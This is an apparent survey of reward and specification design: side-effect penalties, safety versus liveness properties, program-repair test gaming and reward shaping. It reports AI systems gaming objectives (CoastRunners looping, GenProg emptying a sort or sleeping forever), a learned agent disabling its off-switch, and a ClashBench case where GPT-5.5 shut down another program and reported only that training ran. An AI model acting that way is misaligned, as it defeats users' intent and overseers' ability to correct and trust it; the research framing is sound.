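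One alternative is to penalise change in general. A complete ban on irreversible changes would go too far, because a robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* therefore subtracts a penalty that a large enough task reward can outweigh:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state the designer compares the world with, d measures how far the world deviates from it, and β is the weight on d. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the reward for saving a few seconds, but the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

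### Three baselines

Researchers have mainly compared three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step, and then done nothing.

The first two are the same unless something other than the agent, such as people, machines or the weather, changes things.

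### Two ways to measure change

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. However, this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

*Relative reachability* instead measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let R(x; s) be the reachability of state s from state x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version it also shrinks with the number of steps needed. If s_t is the current state, s′ is the baseline and |S| is the number of states, the deviation is

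d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

where the sum runs over every state s. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of other reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return the agent could get under the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

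penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the task reward, λ is the weight, and scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale stops the size of the penalty from depending on the units of the other rewards.

Turner and colleagues filled the set with random reward functions unrelated to vases or people, and as few as five were enough. They argue that this works because an action such as wedging a crate into a corner makes many goals harder at once.

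The penalty counts gains in an agent's ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does this can achieve more than one that lets people shut it down.

### Why doing nothing costs nothing

With the inaction baseline, an agent that has never acted is in the baseline state, at least in a world without chance events, so its deviation is zero. With the stepwise baseline, an idle agent's action is compared with itself, so each term is Qᵢ(s, ∅) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) = 0. No policy can have a penalty below zero, so the earlier proof about penalty-only objectives applies to this part of the objective, and only the task reward can make acting worthwhile. With the starting-state baseline, however, an idle agent loses points whenever the world changes by itself.

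A small example shows how the weight matters. It ignores the robot's position and describes the building only by whether the parcel is delivered and whether the vase is broken. This gives four states, all of which the robot can reach at the start. If it delivers the parcel without breaking the vase, two states remain reachable, because the recipient keeps the parcel. If it also breaks the vase, only one remains. The deviations are therefore 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/4 = 0.75.

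Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, the detour round the vase costs 1 point, and the robot pays the penalty once, at the end.

| Weight β | Deliver, breaking the vase | Deliver by the detour | Stay in the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | −5 | −1 | 0 |

The robot breaks the vase if the penalty's weight is below 4, takes the detour if it is between 4 and 18, and stays in the bay if it is above 18. The penalty applies to the delivery as well as the damage because both remove options.

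There may be no weight at which the detour scores best. If a delivery earned only 2 points, for example, the robot would break the vase at any weight below about 2.7 and stay in its bay at any higher weight.

Attainable utility preservation has a similar threshold. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run. Once a run ends, the agent can earn nothing under any of the other reward functions, so the penalty is 1 after scaling, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. With their usual weight of 0.67, this reward is 0.33. With a weight of 1.5, it would be −0.5, and the agent would do better by never finishing.

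A designer therefore has to find a weight that is neither too small nor too large. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever did best on a hidden score that included safety. A designer who can't list the possible side effects has no such score. Turner and colleagues suggest the more practical method of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

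### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

Two small grid worlds from the 2018 relative-reachability paper show how a penalty can cause bad behaviour. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi.

With the starting-state baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to avoid a penalty. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and the baseline penalizes the agent for that loss even though the agent did not cause it. Taking the sushi is an example of *interference*, in which an agent prevents events that would otherwise have happened and that its task gives it no reason to prevent. The two inaction baselines avoid interference here because the customer also eats the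 sushi when the agent does nothing.

In the second world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The starting-state baseline works well here because the vase was intact at the start. But with the inaction baseline, the agent may take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and then put it back so that it breaks.

*Offsetting* means undoing a result to reduce the penalty for it. In the world where the agent never acted, the vase is broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. An agent that leaves the vase in safety ends with 50 − 15 = 35 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks, ending the deviation after three steps, it keeps 47.

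The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, in the same step as it earns the reward. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline.

A third world tests for ordinary side effects. A box blocks the way to the goal, and if the agent takes the quickest route, it pushes the box into a corner and can never retrieve it. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

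| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase in safety | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did not act at this step | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent with no penalty failed only the box test. It usually behaved well on the sushi and vase tests, so the other agents' failures there came from their penalties.

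Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, including one with an off-switch. Attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline passed all five, but only when the agent had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off-switch.

### Where the stepwise baseline fails

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break even if the agent then does nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice at each step, once after the agent's action and once after doing nothing. In both simulations, the agent does nothing from then on.

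Krakovna and colleagues found a case this remedy does not cover. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

With the inaction baseline, the agent would close the door, because the vase survives in the world where the agent never left home. Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but the designer wants it. The inaction baseline encourages an agent to undo its effects, good or bad, while the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to undo either.

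Both depend on inaction being a sensible default. An agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing for a moment. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might find taking its hands off the wheel to be the least disruptive action.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. A state n steps away contributes γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor.

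On its own, this reward led the agent to take the sushi, because some future tasks become impossible once a customer eats it. The researchers therefore compared the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing since the start. If the idle agent would need n′ steps to reach the same state, the contribution becomes the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The agent then gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the idle agent could not have completed those tasks either.

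The extra reward is a bonus, but in a world without chance events it creates the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world, no policy earns more of this reward than doing nothing. They intended this result, because they say an agent has an interference incentive if it could do better than the default policy when it has no task. Inaction should be optimal for an agent without a task, and the reason to act has to come from the task reward.

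The future-task method was tested in five grid worlds. In the largest, where an agent collects three coins and can get boxes stuck on the way, an agent with no extra reward caused three side effects per run. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state also caused three, because collecting a coin made returning impossible. An approximate version of the future-task method, which used a small neural network, reduced the number to about one. The exact version avoided every side effect in the smaller worlds but ran out of memory in the largest. None of the five tests included the vase on the conveyor belt, where the same baseline had led to offsetting.

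### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in a more complex environment, based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its score, and the test is whether it leaves them alone. Some levels also contain yellow patterns that grow at random.

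During training, the agent lost λ points for each cell that changed from its starting state. The table shows average results for creating patterns in levels without random growth and for removing patterns in levels with random growth. Every figure is a share of the maximum. The damage scores for yellow patterns are about 0.1 even if the agent never touches those patterns.

| Penalty λ | Creating: score | Creating: green damage | Removing: score | Removing: green damage | Removing: yellow damage |
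|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In the levels without random growth, larger penalties reduced both the damage and the work done. Wainwright and Eckersley report that the agents tended towards inaction, but note that an agent may reach the time limit because it is inept rather than cautious.

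In the levels with random growth, the agent interfered on a larger scale when the penalty was 0.5 or 1, destroying nearly all the yellow growth to keep the grid close to its starting state. With a penalty of 1.5, it did almost nothing. In a separate test where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage.

These results are evidence against a simple starting-state penalty, which the researchers expected to perform poorly in environments that change. The researchers did not test relative reachability or attainable utility preservation.

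### Side effects of language-model agents

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grid worlds. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing the other reward functions with scores from any set of overseers and adjusting the penalty's weight after each observed loss. They prove that above some weight, the agent always chooses the baseline action.

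Most of the other recent work measures side effects instead of building a general penalty into the reward. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that a scoring guide cannot list every way a task might go wrong, and adds a separate check for unrequested actions, such as putting extra items in a shopping cart. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions.

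In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task that needed a resource another running task was already using. In 44.5 per cent of runs, the agent finished its own task and made the other one fail. GPT-5.5, asked to start a training job, shut down a program that was using the graphics processor and reported only that training was running. Adding a request to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate by about six percentage points. The researchers built every case around a conflict, so these figures don't measure how often such damage happens in ordinary use.

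Labeling each tool by what it does is a more practical substitute for computing reachability. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels tools as pure calculation, reading, writing or destructive, and requires the user's confirmation before any destructive call. Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone. The designer labels each tool once and does not have to list everything the tool might damage. Small models trained with these rules learned to ask before using familiar tools, but did so much less often with tools they had not seen.

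*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks and checked every change they made against a list of what the user had authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent on tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, and 8.4 per cent on the other tasks.

In a follow-up with three models and 115 tasks, a rule requiring confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent, but task success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that only asked questions would make no unauthorised changes, so the benchmark also counts unnecessary questions.

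## Requirements that something must happen

An agent can avoid making unauthorised changes to files by never changing any file. The same difficulty arises in proving that an ordinary program is correct, because a program that never gives an answer also gives no wrong answers.

In 1967, Robert Floyd showed how to prove two things about a program that runs as a single process and is meant to finish. *Partial correctness* means that the result is right if the program stops, and *termination* means that it does stop. Leslie Lamport was working on programs with several processes running at once, and few such programs should ever stop. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), he therefore generalized partial correctness to *safety properties*, which state that something will not happen, and termination to *liveness properties*, which state that something must happen. In *A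 Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he says that Floyd's work inspired the paper, and describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

In one of Lamport's 1977 examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. He proves that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. The proof also covers runs in which only the consumer ever gets a turn, so it waits forever at an empty buffer. Such a run breaks no safety property, but Lamport notes that a proof of liveness has to exclude it.

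### Definitions based on the start of a run

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the first rigorous definition of liveness, a year after Lamport did the same for safety. It defines a run as an endless sequence of states, and treats a program that stops as repeating its last state forever. A *property* is the set of runs that meet some requirement, and a *prefix* is the part of a run up to some moment.

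- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a prefix after which no continuation can satisfy P.
- P is a liveness property if every prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

"Never break a vase" is a safety property, because a recording that stops just after the vase breaks proves a violation. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is a liveness property, because however long the robot has waited, it could still deliver the parcel later. The definition of liveness allows any sequence of states to follow, even one the robot could not bring about.

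Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a robot might be required to hold a parcel until it reaches the addressee. The safety part is that the robot never lets go of the parcel before then, and the liveness part is that the robot eventually reaches the addressee. A robot that sits in its charging bay holding the parcel meets only the safety part.

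The proof constructs the two parts, S and L, from any property P. S contains every run that never reaches a point where P becomes impossible. L contains every run that satisfies P and every run that does reach such a point. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L, either one that satisfies P or, if P is already impossible, any continuation at all. The runs in both S and L are exactly those that satisfy P.

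Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* describes liveness as execution eventually reaching a desirable state, which is similar to a learning agent reaching a goal state. Alpern and Schneider's definition is broader and includes requirements for progress that never ends, such as the requirement that a lift keep answering calls for as long as people make them.

### A lift that never moves

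Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, set two requirements for a lift. It should go only to floors where somebody has called it, and it should eventually go to every such floor.

Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, can express both as formulas. The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "now or at some later time", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". A W B means that A stays true until B becomes true, or forever if B never does. If cᵢ stands for somebody calling the lift to floor i, and aᵢ for the lift arriving there, then for every floor i:

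- safety: ¬aᵢ W cᵢ
- liveness: □(cᵢ → ◇aᵢ)

Suppose somebody on floor 3 calls the lift. If it goes to floor 5, where nobody has called it, it has violated the safety formula and nothing it does later can change that. If it instead stands still for an hour, it has not yet violated the liveness formula, because it could still go to floor 3.

A lift that never moves never arrives anywhere, so it meets the safety formula for every floor. It fails the liveness formula in any run that includes a call from another floor. A lift that visits every floor in turn and ignores the buttons meets the liveness formula because it eventually reaches every caller, but it fails the safety formula because it also stops at floors nobody requested.

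After one call to floor 3, the safety formula lets the lift return there any number of times without another call. A designer can prevent this by adding □(aᵢ → ○(¬aᵢ W cᵢ)), where ○ means "from the next step", so that each arrival needs a new call. The motionless lift satisfies this formula too.

### Why doing nothing breaks no prohibition

Lampson (2021) writes in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec."

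This follows from the definition of safety under two assumptions. First, only the program changes the state, so an idle run just repeats the starting state. Second, as Lamport assumed, repeating a state a finite number of times never affects whether a run has a property. Suppose an idle run violates a safety property. By definition, there is a moment after which no continuation can satisfy that property. Until then the run has only repeated its starting state, which makes no difference, so no run from that state could have satisfied the property. Doing nothing therefore satisfies every safety property that any program could have satisfied from the same start.

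The argument resembles the earlier proof about penalty-only objectives, and both fail when the world changes by itself. For example, "the pole never falls" is a safety property, but an agent that never moves the cart violates it because the pole falls on its own.

Under the same assumptions, prohibitions that a program could meet separately can also be met together, because an idle program meets them all. Liveness properties can conflict. For example, no lift can satisfy both "eventually stay at floor 1 for good" and "eventually stay at floor 2 for good". Alpern and Schneider use a pair like this in one of their proofs.

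### Deadlines

No test of finite length can detect a violation of a liveness requirement, which says that something must happen "eventually". A passenger who has waited a year for the lift still can't prove that it has broken the requirement. Lampson considers "eventually" to be "not very useful" for this reason, and because people usually want a result within, say, two seconds.

A designer could require the lift to answer every call within 60 seconds, which some versions of temporal logic write as □(cᵢ → ◇≤60 aᵢ). This is a safety property, because once a call has gone 60 seconds without an arrival, nothing that happens later can satisfy the requirement. Yet inaction violates it, because the state now includes a clock that keeps running while the lift stands still.

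| Requirement | Formal type | A lift that never moves | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrive uncalled | Safety | Meets it | On an uncalled arrival |
| Answer every call eventually | Liveness | Fails it | Never |
| Answer every call within 60 seconds | Safety | Fails it | 60 seconds after an unanswered call |

The formal distinction therefore differs slightly from the one between avoiding errors and achieving results. "Deliver the parcel by noon" requires a result, but it is formally a safety property.

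Lampson points out that a proof of liveness often counts steps, and so also gives a time limit. Suppose a lift travels continually up and down a ten-storey building, stopping wherever somebody has called it. In the worst case, somebody on the bottom floor calls just after it leaves, and it has to travel nine floors up and nine down. If each floor takes at most 10 seconds, including any stop, the lift answers every call within three minutes.

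In a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a delivery agent has to cross a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. In the first version, they drown after a short time, and the designer can treat each drowning as a breach of a safety constraint. In the second, they can't climb out but never drown. The agent should still rescue them, but no finite run violates that duty, so safety constraints alone cannot enforce it. Dargasz questions whether a rescue is really a constraint even in the first version, since the agent has to leave one task and take up another.

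A deadline can also remove the incentive to finish once it has passed. A lift required to arrive within 60 seconds fails the requirement whether it arrives a second late or never. A designer who prefers a late lift to none needs to keep a separate, open-ended requirement that the lift eventually arrive.

### Requirements whose condition never arises

The lift's liveness formula has the form "if A happens, B must follow". As Alpern and Schneider note, such a property holds on a run in which neither event happens. Logicians say that the run satisfies the requirement *vacuously*. This is harmless when nobody wants the lift. But a controller that can switch off the call buttons can prevent every call and so meet the requirement without moving the lift. A deadline would not help, because the 60 seconds start only when somebody calls.

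Something similar happened with GenProg, a program-repair system that scores each altered version of a faulty program by how many tests it passes. Westley Weimer, one of its creators, gave an example in a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). One of the first programs GenProg repaired was a small web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The researchers had five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page. GenProg removed the vulnerability by removing the server's ability to handle POST requests. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

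Removing a function is sometimes reasonable. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recall a repair that closed a security hole but disabled one kind of text replacement. When they replayed past requests to a web server, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. They suggest that such a repair may be acceptable when the vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available.

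When the designer wants the system to perform a function, the safest condition for the requirement is an event that the system cannot prevent. For example, a lift required to arrive within 60 seconds of registering a call could meet the requirement by ignoring the button, so it is safer to count the 60 seconds from when somebody presses it.

### The sorting program that returned an empty list

GenProg's best-known failure is a repair that made a sorting program always return an empty list. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, this happened when MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg with tests that checked only whether the output was in order.

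A full specification of sorting also requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Four possible programs compare as follows on an unsorted input such as 3, 1, 2.

| Program | Any output is in order | Any output has the same items | Program finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Returns the input unchanged | No | Yes | Yes |
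| Runs forever | Yes, vacuously | Yes, vacuously | No |
| Returns 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns are safety properties because they concern only what the program must not return. The third is a liveness property. GenProg's version finished promptly, so requiring it to terminate would not have ruled it out. The missing requirement was part of the definition of a correct answer. This case therefore differs from the lift that never moves, although neither system does useful work.

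To catch endless loops, researchers also limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which used almost no processor time and so never reached the limit. A deadline rules out inaction only if its clock keeps running while the agent is idle. For the same reason, a deadline measured in game time would not have stopped a program from pausing Tetris.

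Weimer advises anyone writing a test for program repair to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. An empty program would pass a test that only requires the program to finish within ten seconds, or one that only checks the output for a forbidden phrase.

These questions catch the crudest failures, but a program can do some work and still be wrong. Le Goues and colleagues acknowledge that tests specify only part of what a program should do, so some incorrect program will always pass them. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two similar systems and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect. Weak tests were partly to blame, but many of the repairs gave wrong outputs even on the tests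 and were accepted because of errors in the evaluation software.

### Goals to achieve, maintain or avoid

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before anyone builds it, make a similar distinction. In a method called KAOS, an *achieve* goal is to bring about a condition, a *cease* goal is to end one, a *maintain* goal is to keep one true, and an *avoid* goal is to keep one false. For the lift, "answer every call" is an achieve goal, "keep the doors closed while moving" is a maintain goal, and "never move with too much weight on board" is an avoid goal.

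In KAOS, achieve and cease goals generate behaviour, while maintain and avoid goals restrict it. A parked lift with its doors closed meets both restrictive goals above. A maintain goal can still require action if the condition would otherwise lapse. For example, a heating system has to supply heat to keep a room at 21 degrees in winter.

Engineers then break each goal down until each part can be assigned to a single component. "Passengers reach their floors" might become one requirement that the buttons register every press and another that the motor controller bring the lift within 60 seconds. This also helps prevent vacuous satisfaction, because the controller can no longer meet the overall goal if the buttons register nothing.

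### Agents with declarative goals

A *declarative goal* describes the state an agent should reach and leaves the agent to work out how. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced GOAL, a programming language for agents with declarative goals. They contrast these "goals-to-be" with "goals-to-do", the plans of action that earlier agent languages used as goals.

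Suppose the delivery robot's plan is to drive to desk 12 and open its gripper. If the parcel falls off on the way, the robot can complete both steps without delivering anything. If its goal is "the parcel is on desk 12", the robot keeps that goal until it believes the parcel is there.

A GOAL agent keeps one database of beliefs and another of goals. A goal has to be logically possible, and the agent must not already believe that it is true. If Bφ means that the agent believes φ, and Gφ that φ is one of its goals, the second rule is

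Bφ → ¬Gφ.

The rule excludes goals that an idle agent knows it has already met. A robot that has just started up believes it has hit nobody, so "nobody has been hit" cannot be one of its goals. The programmer would have to put that requirement elsewhere, such as in the conditions that determine when the robot may move.

The same rule removes a goal once the agent believes it has achieved it, and after that the goal gives the agent no reason to protect the result. If "parcel A is on desk 12" and "parcel B is on desk 14" are separate goals, the robot could deliver A, carry it off again and then deliver B. It would have achieved both goals without the two parcels ever being in place at the same time. De Boer and colleagues allow this deliberately, so that an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema without having to be in both places at once. A designer who wants both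 parcels in place at the end has to state that as a single goal.

A declarative goal alone does not make an agent act, because the programmer still has to specify which actions the agent can take and when. De Boer and colleagues therefore provide a logic for proving what a GOAL program will do, and use it to prove an example program correct. For the delivery robot, such a proof would need to assume that the robot's beliefs are accurate. If its camera mistakes desk 11 for desk 12, the robot will drop the goal even though the parcel is on the wrong desk.

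## Specifying a goal state for a learning agent

A learning agent, unlike a GOAL agent, learns by trial and error when to take each action, so its designer has to specify the goal in a form that training can use.

### A partial description of the goal

In classical planning, an older branch of AI, a state is a list of facts, and the goal is a shorter list of facts that must all be true at the end. For the delivery robot, the goal might be "parcel A is on desk 12 and the gripper is empty". This is a partial description of the final state because it doesn't specify anything else, including where the robot is.

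The designer also supplies a model of every action, which specifies what must be true before the robot can take it and what changes afterwards. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that makes every fact in the goal true, often the shortest sequence or the one that uses the fewest resources. Writing the model takes much more work than writing the goal, which fits on one line, and a plan can fail if the model incorrectly describes how the world responds.

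A learning agent can use the same kind of goal without a model. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the state is a point on a plane and the goal fixes only its x coordinate, so every point on one vertical line counts as success.

Designers can easily leave out a condition. For the robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it, Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding two conditions: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

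### A reward for reaching the goal

The simplest way to train an agent on a goal test is to reward it when it passes. If future rewards are discounted, the agent maximises its return by reaching the goal as soon as possible. The designer has almost nothing to do beyond writing the test, but training can be very slow because the agent gets no guidance until it first reaches the goal by accident. Researchers call this kind of reward *sparse*. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) still cites sparse rewards as the reason that goal-reaching tasks are often harder than standard control tasks.

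Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and has n flips to turn a random starting row into a random target row. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, and one attempt visits at most 41 of them, so an untrained agent would reach the target in about one attempt in 27 billion at best. Encouraging it to visit new rows would not help, because there are far too many. A standard learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits in their experiment.

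### Why a cost per step can teach faster

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* compared a goal reward with a step cost in a chain of 60 states, with the agent starting at the left end and the goal at the right. The discount factor, γ, was 0.95. The table shows the value of going straight to the goal from n steps away, and the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. The gap is smallest at the start, 59 steps from the goal, where moving left wastes one step.

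| Rewards | Value from n steps away | Gap at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | γⁿ | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step until the goal | −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) | 0.0485 |
| Both | the sum of the two | 0.0509 |

Wasting a step changes n to n + 1. This lowers the value by (1 − γ)γⁿ under the goal reward and by γⁿ under the step cost, which is 1/(1 − γ) = 20 times as much. The agent learned faster with the step cost, and adding the goal reward made little difference.

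However, raising the goal reward from 1 to 20 would produce the same gap of 0.0485 and still give the agent no guidance before it first reached the goal. The step cost gives it some guidance before then by pushing it away from actions it has already tried. Koenig and Simmons showed that, if the agent's estimates all start at zero, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, but grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states under the step cost.

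A penalty for each step makes the search more orderly but gives the agent no information about where the goal is. Andrychowicz and colleagues' bit-flipping agent lost a point per step and still failed because there were too many possible rows of bits to try.

Intermediate rewards can help or hinder learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* also tested subgoals at every third state of the chain. When the agent lost 0.7 points at each subgoal instead of the usual 1, it learned more slowly than with no subgoals. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose steadily towards the goal. Giving a reward for every state worked well in one carefully designed version, but the agent did much worse in another version that favoured the same policy but made the gap in value between actions almost zero.

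### Extra rewards that change the task

Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, can change which policy is best. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

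In a set of university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short chain of states. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gets 100 for reaching the goal, without discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. The agent then gains 2 points when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back, so it gains a point each time it does both. If it repeats this for long enough, it gets more points than it could by reaching the goal.

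OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

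The boat is a better example of choosing the wrong measure of success than of badly designed reward shaping, which is how Krakovna and colleagues class it. The points were the game's own score and the agent's whole objective, rather than hints the researchers had added. The bicycle, by contrast, is a clear case of a hint that changed the task.

Rewarding each target only once would have ended the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even one-time bonuses can change which course of action scores best.

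### Potential-based shaping

In Klassen's chain, the agent stops gaining from the loop if a move back costs as much extra as a move forward earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

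F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If the run never ends, the discount factor is below one, and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same.

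With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the chain, the agent gains 3 extra points when it moves forward and loses 3 extra points when it moves back. If it moves forward and then back, it still loses 2 points in total, as it did before shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward preserves the best policy in every possible task, apart from rescaling the original reward. Inaccurate potentials can slow learning, but they don't change the best policy.

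Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding these rewards affects learning in exactly the same way as raising the agent's initial estimates by Φ. Shaping therefore works like a first guess about how good each state is.

This helps explain the success of the step cost, which is a form of potential-based shaping. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points, the discount factor is 0.95, and every state has a potential of 20 except the goal, which has a potential of 0. An ordinary step then earns 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1, and the final step earns 20 − 20 = 0. An agent with a step cost and initial estimates of zero therefore learns like an agent that gets 20 points at the goal and initially expects 20 from every action. Each action it tries turns out to be worth less, so it tries the others.

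### When episodes end

The guarantee can fail when episodes are finite. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, give the relation between the shaped return G′ and the original return G for an episode of n steps:

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term depends on where the episode ends. Suppose the delivery robot's potential rises as it gets closer to the right desk, and the episode ends when its battery runs out. With shaping, running out of power beside the desk scores higher than running out in the charging bay, which it otherwise would not. If delivery is risky, the robot may then score higher by stopping beside the desk than by attempting the delivery.

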